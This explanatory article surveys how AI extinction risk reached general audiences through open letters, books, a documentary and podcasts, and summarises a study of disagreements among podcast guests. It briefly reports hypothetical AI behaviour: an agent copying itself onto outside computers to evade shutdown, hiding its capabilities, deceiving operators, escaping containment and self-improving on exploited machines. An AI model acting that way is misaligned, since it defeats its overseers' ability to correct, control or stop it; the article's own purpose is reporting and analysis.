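# Public attention to AI risk: podcasts, mainstream debate and how people weigh AI's benefits against its dangers

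## What is AI risk, and how did it become a subject for general audiences?

AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause serious harm, either through what people do with it or through what AI systems do on their own. These harms range from a hiring program unfairly rejecting applicants to human extinction. For years, specialists did most of the arguing about extinction, in academic books, papers and online forums. After the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the argument spread to newspapers, podcasts, YouTube, a bestselling book and a documentary film, mostly in the United States.

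### The main terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. An example would be a single system that could keep a company's accounts, draft its contracts and write its software, each to a professional standard. Definitions differ slightly. *Big bang, low bar*, by the philosopher Huw Price (2024), applies the term to machines that reach or exceed human cognitive abilities on a wide range of tasks, which sets no upper limit. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every task. No human player can beat the best chess programs, and a superintelligence would have that kind of lead in science, business and war.

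An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. An engineered virus that could kill everyone is one example. Humanity could also survive but lose that power, for example if AI systems ran every government and army and nobody could ever remove them. Present harms, which some studies call immediate risks, are the damage AI does now, as when a bank's software wrongly refuses loans to people from one neighbourhood, or a translator loses her clients to a chatbot.

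Misuse means using AI on purpose to do harm. A terrorist group that gets a chatbot's help to make a nerve agent is misusing AI, and so is a government that tracks its critics with face recognition. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes in ways people cannot stop. For example, a company might order its AI agent to shut down after the agent has already copied itself onto computers the company does not own, where it keeps working.

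People use the term "AI risk" for both misuse, where an AI does what a harmful user wants, and loss of control, where it does something nobody wants, including its builder. The two need different remedies. A company can reduce misuse by vetting its customers and guarding its models against theft, but those measures do little about a system that the company itself cannot stop. Making AI perfectly obedient would remove the fear of losing control, but it would also give a dictator an obedient tool. People who mainly fear misuse by a hostile state may want their own country to build the technology first, while those who fear loss of control tend to see that race as the source of the danger, whoever wins it. The two risks can also combine, since a malicious person could deliberately release a system that nobody can stop.

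The last term, p(doom), is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. In 2026 Liron Shapira, host of the AI risk podcast *Doom Debates*, asked for the p(doom) of Tristan Harris, a former technology designer who now campaigns about the effects of technology on society. Harris answered that without a change of course the world was heading for "the bad future", and put the odds at more than 50%. His figure assumes that nobody changes course, and "the bad future" is a loose description, so someone else who gives the same number may be predicting something quite different.

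Small estimates of the risk may matter too. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He compares AI with commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He offers that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could kill everyone. A familiar objection is that this reasoning would forbid almost anything if someone imagined a large enough catastrophe. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. His reply depends on those probabilities, which he accepts are imprecise and contested expert judgements.

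### Early warnings, 2014 to 2022

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, brought the argument about loss of control to a wider readership in *Superintelligence*, published in Britain in July 2014. He argued that a superintelligence would be hard to control and could take over the world to accomplish its goals. In August Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. In January 2015 both men signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a young American nonprofit, calling for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. Neither man was an AI researcher, and their fame was a large part of why the warnings made the news.

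The public already had plenty of stories about dangerous machines. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 about the stories people commonly hear about AI. The scholars described a split between AI as a threat and AI as a cure for every problem. They also noticed two sorts of frightening story, one in which AI surpasses human intelligence and takes over, and one in which it threatens a person's own livelihood and safety. The researchers did not count actual films or articles, but the scholars' opinions suggest that the contrast between salvation and doom was well established before ChatGPT. Chris Paine's documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), whose interviewees included Musk, covered both the benefits and the dangers.

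### ChatGPT and the statements of 2023

The AI company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Until then, most people had known advanced AI from fiction, but now they could type questions to it at home. By May 2023, millions had turned to chatbots for entertainment, companionship and help with work, Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*.

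The first big public intervention after ChatGPT was another open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk signed, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio (MIT Technology Review, *What's changed since the "pause AI" letter six months ago?*, 2023). According to Roose, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed in March, though few of them worked at the leading labs. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) put the total at more than 30,000 after one year, and it has since risen only to 31,810.

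The letter contains four questions, about propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace us, and "loss of control of our civilization". A person worried about any one of these could sign it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little. He had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in California, and had written about loss of control for two decades. A week after the letter, Time magazine published his essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), which called for a complete shutdown. He wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent large AI training runs. He explained that he wrote so starkly because policymakers would agree to such a large demand only if they understood that their own children were going to die.

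Within days his claim reached the White House briefing room, where Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether AI development meant that "literally everyone on Earth will die". She laughed, as Asher (2023) reported in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*, an article in The Independent. A position that had appeared mostly on specialist forums had now been raised in a mass-market magazine and at a White House press briefing.

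Officials took the subject more seriously in May. President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading AI companies, to discuss regulation. Sam Altman of OpenAI then told a Senate subcommittee that if the technology went wrong, it could "go quite wrong". Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks had won him a Turing Award, computing's highest prize, left Google that month to speak more freely about the dangers.

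On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a well-known one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among them, along with Hinton, Bengio and a former president of Estonia. No leader from Meta signed, and neither did Yann LeCun, who ran Meta's AI research and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. The company heads' signatures made this a different kind of news from the pause letter, because they were warning about their own product while, in Roose's account, many of them raced to build it faster than their competitors.

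The statement is short by design. Its organisers wrote in a preamble, which DW quoted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that experts can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he wanted to unite people who disagreed about the specific dangers and remedies, and that a menu of 30 proposed interventions would have diluted the message. The statement gives an outcome but no cause, so a scientist who feared terrorists with an AI-designed virus could sign it beside one who feared an AI that escaped human control, and readers could not tell which the signers expected. Hendrycks separated the two somewhat in the press release, where he listed malicious use among the "immediate" risks, with misinformation and disempowerment, and treated the threat from future AI to human existence as a further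 problem.

Some people doubted the signers' motives. On the same day, the Los Angeles Times asked in a headline, *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that calls its product dangerous also advertises how powerful it is, but it fits the executives better than the university researchers or Hinton, who had just given up his job. Other critics, including the editors of the journal Nature that June, objected that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

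Governments took up the subject too. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, raised it in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023, and the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November.

### A scenario, a bestseller and a film

The next large wave of attention came in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a dated forecast in the form of a story. It was written by members of the AI Futures Project, founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024 after a public dispute. His co-author Scott Alexander described the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In the story, an invented American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own AI research until its systems far surpass people. In one ending, the company races on and humanity loses. In the other, it catches its most advanced system misbehaving and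 slows down.

According to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027 Media, Reactions, Criticism*, almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks, and 166,000 watched the authors' interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Kokotajlo also appeared on the New York Times technology podcast *Hard Fork* and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, turned the scenario into a YouTube documentary. Its staff had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views, but the video eventually passed 10 million. These totals come from the organisations that made the material. They count visits and views, which may last seconds, while the scenario takes an hour or more to read.

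Vice President J. D. Vance told Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist who had interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast, that he had read AI 2027. What he took from it is less certain. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, by the blogger SE Gyges, cites that conversation as evidence that people broadly took the scenario as a warning about competition with China rather than about careless AI development. If Gyges is right, a story about losing control of AI reached the top of the American government and became an argument for developing it faster. Douthat's own reaction was more ordinary. He told Kokotajlo on the podcast that he spent about two hours thinking dark thoughts after reading the report, and then his job required him to turn to tariffs and the new pope.

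In September 2025, Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die, so governments must stop its development by international agreement. The book reached no. 7 on the New York Times list for combined print and e-book nonfiction and no. 8 among hardcovers, according to the LessWrong forum post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. These ranks only compare the book's sales with those of other books in the same week, and the publisher has not made total sales public.

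Interviews probably reached more people than the book did. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) reported millions of views for the authors' appearances, which included *The Ezra Klein Show*, Sam Harris's podcast *Making Sense* and the political programme *Breaking Points*. People with very different politics endorsed the book, including the actor Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Reviews were sharply divided. The Guardian made it a book of the day, while Stephen Marche, in the New York Times, compared it to a Scientology manual. MIRI's impression was that strangers and members of Congress now took the danger more seriously, but it was asking for donations and acknowledged that it was early to judge the book's effect.

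That autumn the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for a new *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The signers came from well beyond technology and included Prince Harry and the former national security adviser Susan Rice, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The statement later reached 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter.

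*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* brought AI risk to cinemas. Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell, was about to become a father, and he asks his interviewees whether this is a terrible time to have a child. They include Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Yudkowsky, along with Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, researchers known for their work on AI's present harms. Harris, who appears in the film, told Shapira that it was meant to reach a mass audience, people in Kentucky, Louisiana and Kansas who find the subject inaccessible.

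The film opened in 786 American theatres on 27 March 2026. It took $646,020 in its first weekend and $1,271,825 in two weeks, according to The Numbers' box-office page, *The AI Doc*. At $12 a ticket, that is about 106,000 admissions over the two weeks, and fewer than 70 people per theatre over the opening weekend. This is a small audience beside the 10 million views of the YouTube video, or the 100 million people who, according to Shapira, watched *The Social Dilemma*, Harris's earlier Netflix film about social media. Cinema-goers, however, paid to watch a 104-minute film. The box-office figures also exclude people who watched at home after the video release on 14 April. The film opened in Australian cinemas on 14 May, four months before the warnings of September 2026.

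## Where do people hear about AI risk, and how do podcasts differ from news coverage?

Americans probably hear about AI where they get the rest of their news, mostly search engines, news sites, television and social media. Podcasts reach fewer of them, but a podcast can give one guest three hours to explain why AI might kill everyone, which few newspapers or news programmes can do. Pollsters usually ask about news in general rather than news about AI, so their figures show how many people a warning on a podcast could reach, not how many have heard one.

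### Podcast audiences

According to Edison Research's *U.S. Podcast and Online Audio Consumption Reach Record Highs* (2026), 45% of Americans aged 12 and over, or about 130 million people, had listened to or watched a podcast in the previous week. In the previous month, 58% had done so, and 80% had at some point. All three figures are records. Edison, a market research company, surveyed 2,050 people in January 2026. SiriusXM Media, which supported the work, sells podcast advertising and so had an interest in high figures, though about half the sample came from a panel that Edison's parent company recruits at random.

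Pew Research Center's *Podcasts and News Fact Sheet* gives a lower figure. In August 2025, 54% of American adults said they had listened to a podcast in the past year. This yearly figure is probably lower than Edison's monthly one because the surveys differed. Edison included teenagers and counted people who watched podcasts, while Pew asked adults about listening. Someone who watches a show on YouTube might therefore say yes to Edison and no to Pew.

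Many podcast listeners do not use podcasts for news. Pew Research Center's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026), based on an August 2026 survey of 5,166 American adults, found that 32% got news from podcasts often or sometimes, compared with 63% for television and 59% for social media. The podcast figure was up from 22% in 2020 but unchanged since 2025. Only 5% preferred podcasts to every other source. Adults under 50 were more likely to get news from podcasts (37%) than those aged 65 and over (22%), but Republicans (34%) and Democrats (31%) hardly differed.

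The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, reports in *The changing shape and new economics of news podcasting* that 15% of Americans follow a news podcast each week, compared with 11% of Norwegians and 7% of people in Britain. Across the countries in its survey, fewer than 2% of people call podcasts their main source of news. The regular audience is younger, better educated and much more interested in news than the rest of the online population. A warning about AI on a news podcast therefore mostly reaches people who will also see the subject covered elsewhere.

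In a 2025 Pew survey of people who get news from podcasts, 53% trusted it about as much as news from other sources, 23% trusted it more and 23% trusted it less. Republican listeners were about twice as likely as Democrats to trust it more (31% versus 15%). Trusting podcasts as much as other news also implies less trust than it used to, because trust in national news organisations has fallen. In Pew Research Center's *When Americans say they get news from TV, what do they mean?*, 56% of adults have at least some trust in these organisations, down 11 points from March 2025.

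These averages don't show how large the biggest shows are. Pew Research Center's *Young Americans’ experiences with news* ranks *The Joe Rogan Experience*, hosted by the comedian Joe Rogan, as the top podcast of 2025 across Spotify, YouTube and Apple Podcasts. It topped Spotify's list for the sixth year in a row. In January 2025 the Reuters Institute asked Americans whom they had come across in the week after the presidential inauguration. The Irish Examiner's *US news consumers turning to podcasters and AI chatbots* reports that a fifth of the sample had come across Rogan, while the BBC's *Social media now main source of news in US, research suggests* reports almost a quarter. The two outlets probably rounded the same number differently. The figure includes anyone who saw some news or commentary from Rogan, so a person who scrolled past a 30-second clip counts the same as one who listened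 for three hours.

*The Diary of a CEO*, hosted by the British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett, is among the world's most popular podcasts on Spotify. Lex Fridman, a research scientist at MIT, has close to five million YouTube subscribers, and his videos have nearly a billion views, according to *The Idiot* (2025), a profile in the *Columbia Journalism Review*.

A large audience does not show that a podcast is influential. Millions of people may listen without changing their minds, because people choose shows whose hosts they already like and often agree with, and many come for the comedy or the sport. Few people depend on such hosts for news. The Reuters Institute found in 2026 that 15% of Americans get all or most of the news they need from independent creators, a group that includes podcasters, but only 3% use nothing else. Measuring influence requires asking the same people the same questions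 before and after they listen, or comparing listeners with similar people who did not listen.

### How a long interview works

On most podcasts in this debate, a host talks to one guest for hours. A newspaper reporter who quotes a warning about AI will usually get a reply from someone else and print the two together. The podcast format suits the argument about loss of control, because a guest has to explain why an AI system might pursue a goal its makers did not intend, why it might resist correction, and why its makers might fail to notice in time. A news story reduces these steps to a sentence such as "some experts fear AI could escape human control", which gives the conclusion without the reasons. But with only one guest, a podcast has nobody to point out which step is weak.

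The length also changes how guests talk. Fridman's interviews typically run about three hours, and sometimes about nine, and few people can stick to prepared lines for that long. At the end of Musk's fourth interview with Fridman, in November 2023, Fridman asked about his inner life. Musk, briefly taken aback, told him "My mind is a storm". Maddy Crowell, writing in CJR, thought Musk seemed vulnerable for a moment. Listeners can learn a good deal about a person from an interview like this, but much less about whether his company's safety plans would work.

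Listeners also come to feel that they know the host. Researchers for the Reuters Institute set up an online group of 50 regular news podcast users in the United States, Britain and Norway, who kept diaries of what they followed. Many described feeling close to hosts, a one-sided bond that communication scholars call a parasocial attachment. Video seems to strengthen it. One 27-year-old British woman felt more connected to the presenter and the guest when she could see them. Some of this goodwill plausibly passes to a guest whom the host treats with respect, but the researchers did not test that, and 50 keen listeners are not representative of the public.

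Hosts of these shows seldom ask hostile questions. Fridman rarely corrects a guest, and when he does he soon drops the matter. In September 2024 Donald Trump called Kamala Harris a communist on Fridman's podcast. Fridman said that many listeners, himself included, did not think she was one. Trump answered that she was a Marxist, Fridman replied, also wrongly, that her father was one, and the conversation moved on. This habit helps both sides of the AI debate. The head of an AI company can describe his safety measures without having to say what he would do if they failed, and a guest who is certain of extinction does not have to explain how he arrived at his estimate.

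Podcast interviews are also cut into short clips. Publishers told the Reuters Institute that short videos now bring in much of their new audience, because people share them on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube Shorts. The German weekly Die Zeit found that video clips from its podcasts often go viral, while audio clips rarely do. A clip keeps the most striking sentence and loses the qualifications around it. Tristan Harris's figure of more than 50%, for example, assumes that the world does not change course, a condition that would probably be cut first in a ten-second clip. Many people presumably encounter a three-hour interview only through clips, without following the steps of the argument or getting much sense of the guest.

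### The case against Fridman's method, and for it

CJR mainly objects that leaders can now reach a larger audience than a newspaper's without facing serious questions. Siobhan McHugh, a podcast scholar at the University of Wollongong in Australia, called Fridman's work "glorified PR". She described a loop in which gentle treatment attracts famous guests, who attract listeners, who in turn attract more famous guests. Nathan J. Robinson, the editor of Current Affairs magazine, argued that a host has a moral duty to know the subject and challenge falsehoods, because listeners may not recognise propaganda.

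Fridman's early career fits McHugh's description. In 2019 he was the lead author of a disputed MIT study which claimed that drivers do not become distracted when they use Tesla's Autopilot, a system that partly drives the car. Musk noticed the study and invited him to Tesla's headquarters for an interview. The show's audience grew from thousands to millions, and the heads of other technology companies followed Musk as guests. Fridman has told listeners that he is "not a journalist nor a documentary filmmaker" but someone trying to understand other people.

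Bhaskar Sunkara, the founding editor of the socialist magazine Jacobin, defends the method. He has been on the show and liked its open-ended style. He told CJR that people can learn a lot about a speaker's worldview by hearing him talk at length on his own terms, and that this is as valuable as a combative interview. He also thinks journalists should trust listeners not to be convinced by "the last person they listen to". Pew's trust figures fit his view fairly well, since about three-quarters of podcast news listeners trust news from podcasts no more than other news. However, these figures are self-reported, and few people would admit to being easily persuaded.

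Another point in the format's favour is that many of these guests would not have given a reporter three hours, or any time at all, so the alternative to a soft interview is often no interview. Even so, the critics seem to be right about company heads, who have products to sell and plenty of staff to prepare them. Their objection is weaker when the guest is an academic who has spent years on an unfamiliar argument and needs an hour to set it out. In both cases, a host who knew the subject and pressed on one or two weak points would improve the interview without making it hostile. Fridman, who has a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering, is better equipped to do that than most hosts.

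### Who gets invited

The choice of guests matters more on a podcast than in a newspaper, since a single guest supplies nearly all the information in an episode. On *The Diary of a CEO*, Bartlett has interviewed several people who think AI could be catastrophic, including Harris, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton (in June 2025) and a former OpenAI employee who put the chance of disaster at 70%. These guests worry for different reasons, and Harris spends more time on companies' incentives than on the technology. But someone who heard only these episodes could easily conclude that everyone who understands AI is frightened of it.

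Fridman's guests are more mixed. CJR's list includes people who build or finance AI, such as Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks AI will save the world. Demis Hassabis came on in July 2025. Fridman has also interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, and Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears are misguided, for hours each. A regular listener would have heard nearly the whole range of opinion, but months apart, and would have had to remember what Yudkowsky said in 2023 when LeCun disagreed in 2024.

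Hosts need guests who can hold an audience for three hours, which probably favours famous people and strong claims. A researcher who puts the risk at 2% and thinks the evidence is poor may be as well informed as one who says 70%, but it's harder to build an episode around her. The same guests also tend to appear on several shows. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, talked to Fridman in 2024, to Rogan in July 2025 and to Bartlett two months later. Someone who follows all three shows might mistake these interviews for three separate warnings. Some messages about AI also reach the public because someone paid for them.

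### Joe Rogan from 2025 to 2026

Rogan is the host with the largest audience, and he has heard more of these arguments than most listeners. In June 2025 he talked on his show about a proposed ten-year ban on American states enforcing their own AI laws, which the House of Representatives had passed as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. At that point the question was a political one about who should be allowed to regulate AI companies.

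Rogan's episode with Yampolskiy, about extinction, came out two days after the vote. Rogan began with the view, common among people in the industry, that AI will do more good than harm. Yampolskiy told him that AI company leaders privately and publicly put the odds of disaster at around 20 or 30%. His own estimate was 99.9%, because he thinks nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely. Rogan went along with much of this and suggested that such an AI would hide what it could do.

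This conversation has the strengths and weaknesses of podcasts. Yampolskiy had time to explain that his number follows from a claim about control, so a listener who thinks control is possible has a reason to reject the number. But he also made a sweeping statement about people who were not present. Nobody on the programme mentioned LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had argued for years that such fears are overblown.

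In September 2026 Rogan said "we're in trouble". Over fifteen months he had gone from talking about a bill in Congress to general alarm, and he was still talking about AI that November. It is unclear how much Yampolskiy influenced this change, because Rogan had other guests who talked about AI and a lot else happened in those months, including the public warnings of September 2026. "Trouble" is also vague, and could mean anything from mass unemployment to machines that nobody can switch off. Rogan's listeners may not have changed their minds when he did.

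### How news and social media cover AI

Content analysis, the systematic coding of what articles, broadcasts or transcripts say, allows a comparison between channels that a few memorable episodes cannot give. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five channels, but only on the use of language models such as ChatGPT in health. The researchers collected English-language material from December 2022 to December 2024 and used an AI model to discard irrelevant items. This left 21,773 news articles, research press releases, YouTube videos, TikTok videos and Reddit posts. The news articles came from American national and local outlets.

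They coded whether each item covered a single case, such as one patient who asked ChatGPT about knee pain, and whether it put the subject in a wider context, such as how chatbots might affect hospitals. They also checked whether it explained that language models work by generating likely text, not by looking up stored facts.

| Channel | Items | Median length (words) | Single cases | Wider context | Explained how the model works |
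|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 2,254 | 898 | 74.9% | 31.5% | under 3% |
| Research press releases | 634 | 742 | 63.5% | 12.7% | under 3% |
| YouTube | 3,559 | 3,228 | 42.9% | 11.6% | 31.0% |
| TikTok | 3,272 | 228 | 61.9% | 7.1% | 0.2% |
| Reddit | 12,054 | 297 | 49.8% | 6.2% | 1.1% |

News articles were the most likely to connect a story to wider questions, including politics and policy, but they almost never explained the technology. Nearly a third of YouTube videos did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to YouTube's many lectures and tutorials and to the length of its videos. This is the best support in their data for Sunkara's argument, because people with more time do seem to explain more. The median YouTube video is still short compared with a podcast. At 150 words a minute, a three-hour interview contains about 27,000 words, roughly 30 times as many as the median news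 article in the sample. TikTok is the closest platform in the table to podcast clips, and only one in 500 of its videos explained how the model works.

To measure tone, Zhou and colleagues used a program that counts emotional words and scores each item from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive), with 50 as neutral. Coverage was positive overall and became more so over the two years. YouTube and TikTok were the most positive, and their creators used more words of certainty, like "definitely", and fewer like "perhaps". News was neutral on average and more negative than any other channel. Counting words is a crude measure of tone, since an article about illness contains words like "pain" and "death" whatever its writer thinks of AI. But the gap between mostly neutral news and enthusiastic videos is probably real.

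News articles also mentioned risks far more often than TikTok or Reddit posts did. Risks to the quality of information, such as invented answers, bias or fake images, came up in 78.9% of news articles and 76.1% of YouTube videos. Risks to individuals, which include job losses and relying too much on a chatbot's advice, came up in 61.5% of news articles and 61.9% of YouTube videos. Only 3.3% of TikTok videos and 6.2% of Reddit posts mentioned the risk that AI might weaken the human side of care, even though people discussed using chatbots for therapy and companionship most on those two channels.

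An AI model did this coding too, and when the researchers checked its risk labels against human coders on 100 items, it scored 0.74, where 1 would be perfect. That is accurate enough to show large differences between channels but not small ones. A bigger limit is that the study is about health coverage. Its list of risks includes harm to patients, care, information and accountability, but not human extinction. Someone writing about chatbots in a clinic has little reason to bring up superintelligence, so the positive tone of health coverage cannot represent coverage of AI as a whole. The sample also leaves out television and radio, and it ends before *AI 2027* and most of the podcasts in this debate came out.

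Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research which found that global news coverage of AI's dangers focused on social and legal risks and on threats to people's rights, and another study which found that coverage of AI ethics was shallow. Together with their own results, this suggests that newspaper readers in those years would have read plenty about present harms, but would have had to look elsewhere for a full account of why some researchers fear that AI could cause human extinction.

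Few studies of public attitudes to AI analyse the media. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of these attitudes from 2011 to 2025. Nearly 60% relied on surveys, while about eight (3.2%) analysed news media and about eleven (4.4%) analysed social media. Artificial general intelligence was almost absent from the studies. One study found that negative or exaggerated portrayals in popular media can increase people's concern about control and autonomy, and another found that following science news can make people more favourable to AI.

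## What do podcast guests disagree about when they discuss AI risk?

When guests on Lex Fridman's podcast disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, they mostly differ over how advanced AI would behave and what will happen next, and less often over present facts or values, according to *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025). The three organisation researchers revised the study in September 2026 to cover episodes 1 to 493. Fridman asks many of his guests similar questions, which makes their arguments easier to compare.

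### How the study compares arguments

Comparing the arguments in almost 500 interviews by hand would have taken years, so Truong and colleagues used AI language models. The models split each conversation by topic, summarised what the guest said about AI, and reduced each argument to a conclusion and its supporting premises. A DeepSeek model and an Anthropic model did this separately, then a third model compared their answers and decided on the final version.

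Each premise belongs to one of five types. A fact is a claim about the present or past, such as Roman Yampolskiy's point that people have already made chatbots do things their developers did not intend. A forecast is a prediction offered without a reason, such as that human-level AI will arrive gradually. A causal premise is a claim that one thing leads to another, such as that gradual progress leaves time to develop safety measures. A definition gives the meaning of a word, and a value premise is a judgment that something is good or bad. The models also added premises that a guest left unsaid but needed for the conclusion. For example, few guests state that human extinction would be bad.

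This produced 1,943 conclusions on 107 topics. Each conclusion could fall under up to three topics, and the models marked it as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral on each one. On existential risk, they marked 87 conclusions as optimistic, 106 as pessimistic and 16 as neutral. Guests were more often pessimistic about some other dangers, including misinformation and deepfakes (89 of 114 conclusions) and the concentration of power in companies and states (101 of 138).

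On existential risk, "optimistic" here means only that a guest played down the danger of extinction, not that they expected AI to turn out well. Eight guests argued that the danger comes from people who misuse AI, not from AI acting on its own. Five thought that threats such as nuclear weapons, climate change and engineered diseases should come first. One argued that extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by disease, because the AI might go on to do something interesting. The models classified all of these arguments as optimistic.

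Truong and colleagues then paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one on the same topic. For each pair, the models listed the points where the two arguments conflict and picked out the root divergences, which are conflicts that don't follow from any other conflict between the two arguments.

Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, disagree about whether claims of extinction by AI can be tested and whether the story behind them is consistent. Andreessen told Fridman that the claims cannot be tested, and so are not science. Yudkowsky described a specific event to watch for, a system that can deceive its operators or talk its way out of containment. They disagree about whether the claims count as science because they disagree about whether anyone can test them. Andreessen also thinks the story contradicts itself, since it needs an AI clever enough to destroy the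 world but so limited that a bug in its code could send it astray. Yudkowsky thinks the steps fit together: the AI finds security flaws, reaches computers that people watch less closely, and improves itself there. This second disagreement leads them to opposite predictions about whether AI could kill everyone.

### What divides guests over extinction

The models found a real conflict in about 7,500 of roughly 9,200 pairs of arguments on existential risk. Truong and colleagues counted the types of premise at the roots of these conflicts and compared their shares with those expected by chance. For example, if 30% of the premises in two arguments are causal, a root picked at random has a 30% chance of being causal. The table gives the actual shares, with the expected shares in brackets.

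| Type of premise at the root | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Fact | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Value | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.7%) |
| Definition | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

Causes and forecasts make up about two-thirds of the roots of disagreement about existential risk. Facts are the most common kind of premise but only 19.0% of the roots, so guests can apparently accept most of each other's facts and still reach opposite conclusions.

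The 7,500 pairs contain much less information than 7,500 separate arguments would, because they repeat the same 193 conclusions. The researchers allowed for this by repeatedly drawing random samples of the conclusions instead of the pairs. Causal roots were still 11.5 percentage points more common than expected (95% interval 6.4 to 16.9), and forecasts were 15.0 points more common (11.1 to 19.0).

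The researchers define a forecast as a prediction given without a reason. When two arguments diverge at a forecast, one guest has said that something will happen, the other has said that it won't, and the models found no earlier disagreement to explain the difference. This was the case for about a quarter of the roots on existential risk, where Fridman would have had to ask another question for listeners to learn why the guests differed.

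Most of the causal disputes concern how much people can control what they build. In the 2025 version, Truong and colleagues traced them to optimists tending to see AI as something people design, while pessimists see it as something that develops properties its makers cannot foresee. The most common pessimistic argument (12 guests) is that a very capable AI with goals unlike ours would push humanity aside as it pursued them. The most common optimistic argument (10 guests) is that AI is narrow and improves gradually, so nothing like superintelligence is near. A person could accept both, since the first is about what a superintelligence would do and the second is about whether one will exist soon. The interviews go back to 2018, and the optimistic argument becomes less convincing as AI improves.

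### Yann LeCun against Roman Yampolskiy

On Fridman's podcast in March 2024, Yann LeCun called the extinction scenarios preposterous. Yampolskiy, who appeared in June, was almost certain of disaster, and he still was on Rogan's show a year later. The 2025 version of the study set out both arguments in full, with 12 premises for LeCun and 31 for Yampolskiy. It allowed only one root disagreement for each pair, and the models identified control as the root of this one. LeCun thinks designers can control how an AI behaves, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligence.

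The models classed this root of the disagreement as a fact. That label is strange, because no superintelligence exists to observe, and whether a given design would produce obedience is a causal question.

The summary also leaves out an important concession that LeCun made in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, where he agreed with his critics that language models "are not controllable". He is confident about a different kind of system, which he calls objective-driven AI. It would choose each answer by trying to satisfy a stated objective, which could include guardrails such as a rule to obey humans unless this would hurt other humans. So LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about the chatbots of 2024, but disagree about whether a better design would solve the problem. One test would be to build an objective-driven system and invite skilled people to break its guardrails. If they broke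 them easily, LeCun's case would be much weaker. If they failed, Yampolskiy could still reply that control will break down at some higher level of ability. The leading AI products still run on language models, so LeCun's reassurance does not cover them.

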